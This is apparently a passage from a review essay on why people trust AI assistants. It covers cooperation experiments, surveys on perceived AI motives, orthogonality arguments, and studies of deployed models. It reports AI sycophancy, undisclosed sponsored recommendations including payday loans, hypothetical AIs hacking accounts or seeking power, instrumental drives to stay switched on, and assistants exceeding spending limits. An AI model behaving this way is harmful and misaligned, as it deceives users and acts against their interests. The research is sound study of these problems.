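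Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play either GPT-5.2 or another person. Those playing the AI were told so, and some could chat with it freely. Without chat, participants cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. Chatting once before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent. Participants who chatted before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI, though this gap had largely closed by the last three games.

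The AI opened by cooperating at least nine times out of ten even without chat, so its behaviour alone didn't get most people to cooperate. Talking to it probably made them more confident about what it would do. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the AI was predictable. It followed the rule it stated and rarely defected first, so there was little to repair later.

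People also seemed to use different strategies with human and AI partners. When they could chat every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, at an estimated 40 percent, and nobody appeared to use it against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was unconditional cooperation, also at an estimated 40 percent, compared with 15 percent against a person. But cooperation was so common that these strategies often led to identical play. Someone whose partner never defected might still have punished a defection if one had occurred.

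Cooperating was also the most profitable way to play against the AI, so these high rates don't show that participants cared about its points. They also don't show that chat removed a machine penalty, because no participants played another person without chat, and there may have been no penalty to begin with.

### When nobody can single out the machine

One machine may matter less in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analysed data from 236 people who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. The researchers introduced the bot as either a human or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the pot grew by half before the four players split it equally, so a player got back 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed.

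Contributions hardly differed between the groups. The estimated gap was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than five tokens in either direction, which is stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference. Participants tended to give more after rounds in which the others, or they themselves, had given more. Their own previous contribution was the stronger predictor, which may reflect habit as much as any response to the group.

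The label should have had some effect if people cared only about the humans. Contributing a token costs the contributor 0.625 and gives each of the three others 0.375, so it is worthwhile if the weights she puts on their payoffs add up to at least 1.67. Those weights must average at least 0.56 if she cares about all three, and 0.83 if she cares about only the two humans.

However, participants saw only the group's total, so they had little reason to think about the fourth player. Whether the bot contributed everything or nothing made no reliable difference to what people gave. If participants didn't react to what the bot did, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to its name. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups in which individual contributions are hidden. They also cite a study by Makovi and colleagues that did find a machine penalty when participants believed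 that all their partners were machines.

### Belief, obligation and predictability

Yasseri and colleagues argue that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to return its cooperation are separate parts of cooperation. Confidence in the partner's predictability is a third part. Someone can cooperate with a machine because she thinks it means well, because she thinks she owes it something, or because she knows what it will do next. Researchers can't tell which from the cooperation rate alone.

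Researchers can most easily isolate belief about intent in the truster's choice of how much to send, if they vary the partner's description and show participants none of its behaviour, as Samson and Zaleskiewicz did. Even then, people may send more to a friendly partner because they like it. Researchers could measure this effect with a dictator game that uses the same descriptions, since the partner can't return anything, and subtract it from the amount sent in the trust game.

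The clearest sign of obligation is how responders act once they know their partner has cooperated. Von Schenk and colleagues varied who received a machine's money in a dictator game, which let them separate concern for the machine from concern for a person behind it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of predictability. Anwar and Georgalos replaced a person with an AI, which changed both the partner's identity and its behaviour. A cleaner test would use two machines that cooperate equally often and have the same stated aims, one following a pattern that players can learn and the other choosing at random.

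The distinction affects what we can infer about trust from the machine penalty. A traveller who gives an assistant access to her bank account is in the position of the truster, and her obligations to the assistant have little to do with whether her money is safe. Low cooperation with machines can therefore mean that people feel free to exploit them, even when they are quite willing to risk trusting them, as the American trusters were.

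## Ratings, vignettes and surveys of AI motives

Researchers can ask people directly what they believe about a machine, rather than infer it from what they do with their money in economic games. A questionnaire is cheap and can cover machines that nobody has built yet, but participants lose nothing by answering carelessly, and their answer to one question can influence their answer to the next.

### Inferring good motives from intelligence

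If the traveller hears that a new version of her assistant is much more intelligent, she will probably expect it to be better at finding flights, but she may also expect it to care more about what she pays. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine studies with about 3,900 participants, mostly in Britain, and preregistered all of them by recording their plans before collecting the data.

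In four pilot studies about AI alone, participants read experts' optimistic or pessimistic predictions about AI's future intelligence, a description of an AI that had done well or badly on a new task, or a story about a breakthrough that suddenly made an AI more intelligent. In all four studies, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

The main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In the first, 695 participants read that experts had rated one of the two as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants who read that the agent was highly intelligent rated it as more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. The difference in intelligence accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in these ratings, a moderately large effect.

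In the second, 739 participants rated an agent before and after a breakthrough, which was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. When the breakthrough raised intelligence, OmegaAI's morality rating rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and Tom's by only 0.2. Myers and Everett find this surprising because an intelligent person, who depends on other people's cooperation, has practical reasons to behave well that a machine may lack.

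A more intelligent AI might understand moral norms better without caring about them, as some psychopaths do. In the later studies, the researchers therefore asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting which actions would turn out badly and explaining why something was wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, good or bad.

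The table shows how ratings changed when the agent became more intelligent. In one study, 362 people rated the agent on seven-point scales before and after it became more intelligent. In the other, 365 people directly rated how much they expected each quality to change, and the figures are average changes divided by the standard deviation.

| Quality | OmegaAI, change in points | Tom, change in points | OmegaAI, expected change | Tom, expected change |
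|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.5 | +2.4 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Moral motivation | +1.75 | +0.8 | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | +2.0 | +0.2 | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Dangerousness | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.46 | +0.20 |

Participants expected intelligence to improve moral competence most, which is reasonable. But they also expected it to improve moral motivation substantially, and in the before-and-after study the expected improvement in motivation was twice as large for the AI as for the man.

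Some of that rise may have a less worrying explanation. The agent started out with very low intelligence, and participants may have given it a low rating for motivation because they doubted that such a simple machine could be motivated by anything. They may then have rated it higher partly because it now seemed capable of having motives. Two of the pilots reduced this problem by starting with an ordinary AI, but they asked only about morality in general.

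Another possibility is a halo effect, in which one good quality makes an agent look better in every way. Myers and Everett doubt that this is the full explanation, partly because raising an agent's morality increased its intelligence ratings more than raising its intelligence increased its morality ratings. But their figures show this asymmetry only for Tom. For OmegaAI, more intelligence raised morality ratings by about 1.1 points, and more morality raised intelligence ratings by about 1.0. Participants also expected intelligence to affect competence more than motivation, which is better evidence against a simple halo effect.

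### Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

Myers and Everett think the inference is risky because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong set it out in 2012 and 2013. Armstrong makes exceptions for goals that are too complex or that concern the agent's own intelligence.

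The argument treats intelligence as skill at choosing actions that achieve a goal. A more intelligent agent knows more about the world and predicts the results of its actions better, which helps it reach its goal. But facts about the world don't by themselves determine what an agent should want. Bostrom's example is an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible. It could fully understand that people don't want to become raw material for paperclips and still have no reason to care. Expecting intelligence to produce morality, Armstrong says, is like wondering how well a chess computer must play before it starts feeding the hungry.

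An agent could be dangerous without ill will. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so agents with different goals may all seek them. People who look for signs of cruelty in a machine could miss this danger.

Some philosophers think intelligence and morality are linked. Socrates held that nobody knowingly does wrong. A modern version of this view claims that if there are moral facts, a more intelligent agent is more likely to discover them, and that if recognising a moral reason is enough to motivate any rational agent, it will also act on what it discovers. The second claim is harder to defend, since a psychopath, for example, seems able to recognise a moral norm without feeling any pull to follow it.

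The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it can be true even if intelligent machines usually behave well. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that, among deployed AI systems, more capable models tend to match people's moral intuitions more closely. They attribute this mainly to developers' work, such as training models on human feedback and testing them for harmful behaviour. A capable model doesn't match those intuitions as closely if it lacks this training or if somebody has retrained it to remove the effects.

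Someone who knows only that a product is highly capable might be right to expect better behaviour from it, because the companies that can afford to build the most capable models have also tended to invest in safety training. This inference fails when a capable model lacks safeguards, for example because someone has removed them from an openly available model. If people believed that intelligence alone made AI safe, they might stop demanding the safety training that has made their belief roughly correct.

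In the breakthrough studies, only intelligence changed, so participants had no stated reason to expect more safety training. They may still have assumed that responsible developers would provide it. Myers and Everett consider this unlikely, partly because people drew the same inference about Tom, who has no developer. But people could well judge Tom and an AI for different reasons.

Even if a model's moral judgments are good, the traveller can't be sure it will act on her behalf. The questions about motivation come closest to measuring a positive welfare weight, but they concern people in general rather than this traveller. An assistant could care about fairness and avoiding harm and still recommend the sponsored flight, if it saw nothing wrong with that.

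### More trustworthy and more dangerous

In the before-and-after study, participants rated OmegaAI about 1.8 points less trustworthy than Tom before the breakthrough and about as trustworthy as him afterwards. Tom's trust rating didn't rise, although participants thought his motives had improved. Myers and Everett suggest that people can easily imagine a clever person being cruel, but mostly think of a badly behaved machine as one that doesn't understand what it is doing.

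When participants directly rated the changes they expected, moral motivation predicted trust better than moral competence did. Among participants with the same expectations about competence, those who expected motivation to rise by 10 points more, on a scale from −50 to 50, expected trustworthiness to rise by 6.6 points more. With motivation held constant, a 10-point larger expected rise in competence went with a 2.2-point smaller expected rise in trustworthiness. This may be because people distrust an agent that understands morality without caring about it. The negative sign could also be misleading, because the two ratings were probably strongly correlated, which can make a regression give one of them the wrong sign.

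The results for danger were less consistent. A more intelligent AI seemed more dangerous in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in two, though the evidence for a decrease was weak in one of those two, the before-and-after study. Two studies found no clear effect. In the study with 739 people, only a rise in morality made the AI seem less dangerous.

In the last study, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The decision rule allows for both, although Myers and Everett call this a paradox. Suppose an upgrade raises the chance that an assistant serves the traveller from 80 to 92 percent, but also lets it make payments, which raises the most she could lose from $10 to $990. If she gains $10 when it serves her, both before and after the upgrade, her expected gain of $6 becomes an expected loss of $70. She is therefore right to think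 better of its aims and to be more afraid of it.

### How much do perceived motives add?

People can distrust a machine even when they think it works very well. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers but which people strongly distrust, largely because they see them as less moral. A 2026 study by Claessens and Everett, which Myers and Everett summarise, covered AI in general and 20 specific systems. Perceived performance (reliability and competence) and perceived morality (ethicality and sincerity) both predicted how much people trusted these systems.

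Two surveys in China give a better idea of how much each kind of belief matters. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* (Gong and Gong, 2026) reports a survey of 312 people who weren't professional programmers but had used AI to help develop software. They answered questions about the agents they used. One scale, "perceived intention alignment", covered whether the agent followed the constraints in the user's prompts, pursued goals consistent with the user's intentions, and kept to the user's goals over a long conversation. These items are mostly about acting on the user's behalf, and none covered whether the agent cared about the user or whom else it might serve.

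Gong and Gong fitted a model in which users' impressions of an agent affect how reliable they think it is, and perceived reliability then affects trust. The path coefficients to perceived reliability were 0.48 for intention alignment, 0.60 for how well users understood the agent's reasoning, and 0.09 for how much control they felt they had. Multiplying each by the coefficient from perceived reliability to trust, 0.72, gives indirect associations with trust of 0.34, 0.43 and 0.07, the last of which was not statistically significant.

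This model probably understates how closely intention alignment is related to trust, because it links the two only through reliability. The published correlations are 0.66 between reliability and trust, 0.57 between intention alignment and trust, and 0.49 between reliability and intention alignment. These correlations imply that reliability alone accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in trust, and that adding intention alignment raises this to about 52 percent. So among users who considered the agent equally reliable, those who thought it was following their intentions tended to trust it more.

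The true contribution could be larger or smaller than these eight percentage points. One of the three trust questions asked whether the agent was reliable, so the measures of trust and reliability overlapped. Users also answered all the questions in one sitting, and those who felt positive about AI at the time may have agreed with every statement. Gong and Gong estimate that a shared factor of this kind accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the answers.

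The association between intention alignment and reliability was nearly twice as strong among users who were more confident in their own expertise (0.52 compared with 0.28). The researchers had expected these users to pay less attention to intention alignment, since they could judge the output for themselves. Perhaps a person has to know a field fairly well to notice whether an agent has done what she asked or something that only looks similar.

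Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, used a much larger survey with separate questions about competence, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of Mayer and colleagues' scheme. Interviewers visiting households across China obtained 10,294 valid responses. The main analysis covered the 6,617 people who didn't answer "do not know" to key questions. The table shows how strongly each belief about automated technology was associated with people's views of AI, after controlling for the other beliefs and knowledge of AI.

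| Belief | Perceived benefits | Perceived risks | Acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is competent | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| It is benevolent | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| It has integrity | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

People saw less risk in AI if they thought automated technology meant well, but not if they thought it was competent, perhaps because a capable system can also do more damage. This result fits the idea that people consider an agent's aims when they judge what could go wrong.

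But belief in benevolence added very little to acceptance, which Ding and colleagues measured as willingness to accept eleven uses of AI, from household robots to virtual companions. Acceptance depended mainly on perceived benefits. People who saw more risk were slightly more accepting, possibly because they had thought more about AI or felt that government regulation protected them. Accepting household robots in principle requires much less trust than giving one particular assistant access to a bank account. The survey used a single question for each of the three beliefs, so the differences between them are approximate.

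### When a machine chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants rated how much the AI and the user had each caused the resulting losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's average rating was 80.4 and the user's was 42.2. Participants also blamed the AI more (78 compared with 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome.

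In this story, the AI and the user both wanted money, so in one sense they shared a goal. But the AI failed to act on the user's behalf, because he presumably wouldn't have approved of theft. A second study, with about 160 participants, compared this case with two others. In one, the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, which is plain misuse. In the other, the AI decided on its own to seek more influence over society and stole the money to get it.

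| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants held the AI more responsible when it chose the harmful means, but no more so when it also chose the goal. This is striking because an AI that seeks power for itself seems much more dangerous than one that carries out an order badly. Choosing the means independently may be enough for people to treat an AI as responsible. Participants may also have found both crimes so serious that the motive hardly mattered, or have rated only how the theft came about.

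The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people ascribe independent goals to AI. Someone can call a storm the cause of a shipwreck without thinking that the storm wanted it. Blame is closer to a judgment about intentions, and in the first study about a quarter of participants' explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability. But participants learned from the stories what the AI had decided, so the results show at most that people can accept that an AI made a decision, not that anyone would infer this from its behaviour.

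Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts, participants rated the person above 90 on average as a cause and the AI below 30. When an AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out, participants still held the person more responsible. They seem to think people are free to refuse an order in a way that an AI is not.

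Another study added a developer that had skipped safety tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI that chose to hack. Adding the developer lowered the user's rating but not the AI's. In the last study, the AI consisted of a language model that translated the user's request into the steps of the hack and a separate tool that carried out the theft. Participants gave the tool a higher causal rating (78) than the model (69), so closeness to the harm evidently affects ratings too. People who judge real AI systems this way might pay too much attention to the component that acted and too little to the one that planned the action.

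### Stated trust and action

All of these answers were about hypothetical machines or about AI in general, and people don't always act on the trust they express. Everett and colleagues report that many studies have found people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it. The preprint on moral advisers mentioned at the start found the opposite mismatch.

Describing a machine as more capable can lead people to trust it with more money. In one experiment from *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024), 150 participants played a trust game with a bot and sent it more when they had read that it could plan its actions and exercise self-control. This description made no difference in a dictator game, where the bot could return nothing, so participants weren't simply being generous to a bot that impressed them.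 In that game, they gave more only if they had read that the bot could feel pain.

In a trust game like Samson and Zaleskiewicz's, ability is a good reason to send money only if the other player has decent aims. Participants may have inferred motives from ability, as Myers and Everett's participants did. Or they may have thought that a bot with no self-control couldn't return anything on purpose. The researchers asked about perceived minds rather than good intentions, so the results fit either explanation.

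*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show a clear gap between trust and action. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisers.

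Participants rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human ones, by 0.92 standard deviations, and their advice as better and more convincing. But they gave about the same amount in each condition, with averages of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. Even if everyone had followed the advice exactly, donations in the two groups would have differed by less than a pound, which is far too small a difference for the experiment to detect. The similar donations therefore don't show that people ignored the adviser they trusted more, but they do show that a large difference in rated trust need not lead to a difference in behaviour.

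The trust ratings may also have had little to do with the advisers' aims. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and participants may have taken the longer advice as a sign of effort. Participants also considered advisers less manipulative the more the advice agreed with their own first idea, whether the adviser was human or AI. Agreement is poor evidence of honesty, since a manipulative adviser also has good reason to agree.

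A better test would use advisers that recommend different things. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested giving much less. If it had argued for giving the full amount with half of the participants, the researchers could have seen whether those who called it trustworthy were willing to give up money on its advice.

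## AI assistants in use: agreement, advertising and unauthorized action

Most of the machines in the surveys and vignettes were imaginary. People who use a real assistant can judge it by how it treats them, such as whether it takes their side, sounds confident or seems to know what matters to them. These are often reasonable signs of good intentions or knowledge in a human adviser. But they are useful for judging an assistant only if assistants that serve the user behave this way more often than those that don't.

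### Agreement

Language models often side with the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or irresponsible actions, such as lying about having sent some documents.

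The 47 percent figure is based only on replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For a typical model, that was 1,432 replies out of about 6,500. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still endorsed actions far more often than people did, even with the other replies included. The forum posts don't have this problem because the researchers made the models give a verdict.

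Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and unacceptable. The table shows the estimated effect of a reply that took the participant's side, compared with one that didn't. Trust was measured on a scale from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

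| | Imagined dispute, reply style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
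| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants trusted the agreeable adviser more, although it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The measure of moral trust averages six ratings, including whether the adviser is truthful, is considerate and "has goodwill". It is therefore close to a belief in a positive welfare weight, but participants may have rated the agreeable adviser higher because it seemed more honest rather than more caring.

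The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so they can't show whether agreement raised trust or condemnation lowered it. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement. The "dependence" in the title refers to how likely people said they were, after a single exchange, to use the adviser again. This is weak evidence that they would come to depend on it.

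In the second experiment, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants rated the supposed human's morals about 1.1 points higher than the AI's. But an agreeable reply changed their view of their own behaviour by about the same amount whether they thought a person or AI had written it. People can therefore doubt an adviser's character and still let it persuade them that they were right.

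It can be reasonable to think better of an adviser that agrees with you. Suppose a participant is 90 percent sure she behaved well. She should expect a perfect judge to agree with her 90 percent of the time, and a judge that answers at random to agree 50 percent of the time. If she first thought she was equally likely to have either judge, agreement raises her confidence that she has the perfect one from 50 to 64 percent.

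But a flatterer would agree every time. If she thought an honest judge and a flatterer were equally likely, agreement should slightly lower her confidence that the judge is honest, to 47 percent. Disagreement would be much more informative, because it would rule out a flatterer. Participants' reactions fit the first calculation but not this one, since agreement raised their trust in the adviser's morals about as much as their trust in its performance.

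### Why familiar signs can mislead

Kubsch (2026) gives a theoretical account of this problem in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*. He starts from an objection by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are hard to deceive. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers. A person who speaks confidently damages her reputation if she is often wrong, so listeners have some reason to take confidence as a sign of knowledge.

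Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people prefer fluent, confident answers. Training therefore encourages fluency and confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and the model has no reputation to lose. Suppose human advisers sound confident in 90 percent of their correct answers and 30 percent of their wrong ones. Confidence then triples the odds that an answer is correct. If training makes a model sound confident in 90 percent of its correct answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, its confidence carries no information about whether an answer is correct, even though it sounds like a knowledgeable person's.

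References can mislead in the same way, because a fabricated one looks real until someone tries to find it. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5 percent of the references were fabricated in research proposals a leading model had drafted without drawing on the literature.

Kubsch writes mainly about students judging whether scientific claims are true, so his argument is more about signs of knowledge than signs of good will. But he also applies it to agreement, citing a 2025 study in which Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeable model and trusted it more, and that brief exchanges with it hardened their views and made them more certain. The argument about accountability seems to apply here too, because a friend who backs someone in a dispute may later have to defend that judgment to people who know the other side, and a chatbot never meets those people.

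The argument may go too far if it implies that nobody is held accountable for a flattering model. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a public backlash over its sycophancy. A developer can therefore lose something when its model flatters people, but only if they notice the flattery. In the preprint, participants were about as likely to call the agreeable model objective or fair as the critical one. They also rated the agreeable model's replies higher in quality, so a developer that trained on such ratings would reward flattery.

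Kubsch recommends that people judge an answer by its content rather than its manner, and take it to someone who can check it when they don't know enough to judge it themselves. He distinguishes general suspicion from the ability to tell sound answers from unsound ones. Participants trusted a reply less when told that AI had written it, whether or not it was flattering, so the label made them more suspicious but no better at spotting flattery. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether vigilance, measured as a lasting disposition, protects people when an AI is confidently wrong.

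### Sponsored answers

Flattery can mislead people even when nobody pays for it, but advertising adds a third party whose interests may conflict with the user's. According to Maier and colleagues, who repeated the flight test, Google brought ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began a pilot of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the pilot was reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

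In the flight test, Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a particular flight on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models brought up a sponsored alternative at least sometimes, and most did so more than half the time. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when models raised the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average and left out the price 21 percent of the time.

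Maier and colleagues found similar rates of undisclosed sponsorship, 72 percent for ten openly available models and 69 percent for two from OpenAI. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used GPT-4o to decide whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. The measured rate also depends on what the judging model can read. In an early version of the replication, it could read the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so it counted almost every reply as a disclosure.

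A model can behave well in one respect and badly in another. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it did not disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time. A traveller could correctly judge its description to be balanced and still not know that a sponsor was involved. The website could solve this by labelling the flight as sponsored instead of relying on the model to say so.

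Good work is also weak evidence that an assistant has no sponsor. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, students asked for help with maths problems, and the models had instructions to promote paid study services if this was necessary for the student's benefit. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a service in 47 percent of its replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing a model to serve ads lowered its performance on some benchmarks by only about 2 percent, a change that a user could hardly detect from the quality of the answers.

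Comparing experiences with other users may not help much either, because models treat users differently. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor, so a rich traveller and a poor one could honestly disagree about whether the same assistant favours sponsors.

In the most serious test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice. The models again had instructions to promote their sponsors only if this was necessary for the user's benefit, but the sponsors were now payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them more than 60 percent of the time. In the replication, OpenAI's two models did so in all 200 trials, and the ten others together did so in 958 of 1,000.

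The replication counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so some of these replies may have been warnings. Maier and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent were miscounted, but they checked only 30 replies. Even with no mistakes in a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 10 percent. At that rate, a large majority of the replies would still have promoted a harmful loan.

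These results don't show that the models were trying to maximise the company's income. When Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission, most models responded to wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Many seemed to follow the suggestion to favour sponsors regardless of how much the company would earn. However, some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

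Users can protect themselves from some of this without knowing what the model is trying to do. Maier and colleagues had users first ask for a neutral table comparing the options. This cut sponsored recommendations from 47 to 1 percent in the ten openly available models and from 53 percent to zero in OpenAI's two. The request probably works because it shows the user both prices, and a model that rarely states anything false can then do little to favour the sponsor. It wouldn't help with a flight that the assistant never lists. The researchers also don't expect price comparisons or better-informed users to solve the problem of payday loans.

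### Whether users notice, and what disclosure does

Both studies tested models, so they can't show how many people would notice a sponsored answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that ads can be hard to recognise when a model blends them into its answer. To avoid this, it proposes a system that inserts finished, labelled ads between paragraphs the model has already written, so the advertiser has no influence on the answer's wording.

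In April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, Xu and colleagues also surveyed 48 people. More than half expected ads in chatbot answers within a year, but only two called such ads acceptable, and 31 called them unacceptable. In written comments, they worried most often about trust and objectivity. One feared that people who trust an AI would miss hidden ads and unknowingly make biased choices. The sample is far too small to estimate what the public thinks, but the comments suggest that some people already know their trust could make them easier to mislead.

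In the credit card experiments described earlier, people discounted advice when they knew that the adviser earned a bonus, so disclosure would probably lower trust in a recommendation. But those participants learned exactly who would gain and how much, which is far more than the traveller learns from a small "sponsored" label. If the label appears only on the ad, it may even reassure her that the rest of the answer is impartial. That conclusion would be reasonable under Xu and colleagues' system, but mistaken if the sponsor had also influenced the model's own recommendation.

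Disclosure can also lower trust without reducing influence. The AI label in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment had this effect, although it disclosed who wrote the reply rather than who paid for it. Experiments on sponsored chatbots should therefore measure people's choices as well as their trust in the assistant.

### Knowing someone's values and serving her interests

An assistant may seem to share a user's goals because it can describe those goals accurately. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people talked with a chatbot for a month, writing about 160 messages each on average, and then examined what an AI had learned about them.

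In two-hour interviews, participants saw a map of the topics the AI had identified as important to them, judged how well it could answer questions as they would, and read its explanations of its conclusions about their values. They liked seeing themselves from the outside, but objected when it missed cultural nuances or exaggerated something they had mentioned in passing. They were most willing to accept its imitations of them when it matched both their opinions and how strongly they would have expressed them.

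The AI also predicted participants' answers to a standard questionnaire on values. Its predictions agreed moderately well with their answers, but it overestimated how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimated how much they valued tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values.

Yun and colleagues warn that this conviction could make people vulnerable to agents that are "value-aware, yet welfare-misaligned". They call it "weaponized empathy" when an agent uses its apparent understanding of a person to mislead her. An assistant can estimate well how a traveller ranks outcomes without basing its own choices on that ranking. If it knows that she hates missing connections, it can use that knowledge to find her a reliable flight or to frighten her into buying an expensive one.

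People are well placed to judge whether an assistant describes their values accurately, because they can compare the description with what they know about themselves. But an accurate description is little evidence of good will, since an assistant trying to sell them things would need one too. People who feel understood may still feel cared for, since participants in the brownie experiments expected caring and knowledge to go together.

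The interviews don't show how many people take that step. Someone can believe that an AI understands her values and still refuse to let it spend her money. Researchers could give two groups equally accurate accounts of their values, tell only one group that the assistant earns commissions, and compare how much each group lets it do.

### When an assistant goes beyond its instructions

An assistant's unauthorized action may not reflect its goals, even though it can look like direct evidence of them because the assistant wasn't just following orders. Wu and colleagues mention a well-known case in which Air Canada's customer chatbot promised a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline eventually had to honour it. A deliberate promise would suggest that the chatbot put the customer's welfare above the company's, but it more likely got the policy wrong and could just as easily have invented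 a fee.

Telling a model whose interests to serve makes its own tendencies easier to see. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still recommended it, often more than 90 percent of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it much less often than before when told to serve only the customer, and even when told to serve only the company.

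Recommending the wrong flight is much less serious than paying for one without permission, but it raises the same question about what the model is trying to do. Both kinds of model departed from the website's instructions, one to the traveller's disadvantage and the other to her benefit. She may prefer the second, but its behaviour is closer to looking after her welfare than to acting on her behalf. An assistant that overrides the company for her own good might also go against her wishes for that reason, as her worried brother might.

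Suppose the traveller lets her assistant spend up to $700 and it books a $1,300 flight. It may have misread the limit, predicted that she would be happier on the better flight, or chosen the flight because it paid a commission. These explanations imply different goals, but a single booking can't show which is right. If the assistant overspends just as often in repeated runs with no commission, the commission can't be the reason. Researchers could then state the limit more clearly, which should reduce overspending caused by misreading but have less effect if the assistant exceeds the limit because it predicts she would prefer the better flight.

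The public may not make these distinctions when it hears about such a case. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI about equally for stealing money whether it was trying to carry out a user's request or gain influence for itself. If people respond to real incidents the same way, a fall in trust after one would not show that they think the agent has its own goals. They may only think it is unsafe to give the agent access to anything valuable.

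### Why use is poor evidence of trust

According to Xu and colleagues, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million paying subscribers. These figures show that many people rely on it for at least some things, but not whether they believe it shares their goals.

Under the decision rule, people with little to lose can reasonably use an assistant whose aims they doubt. They may also use it out of habit or because their employer pays for it. A count of weekly visits does not distinguish between these users.

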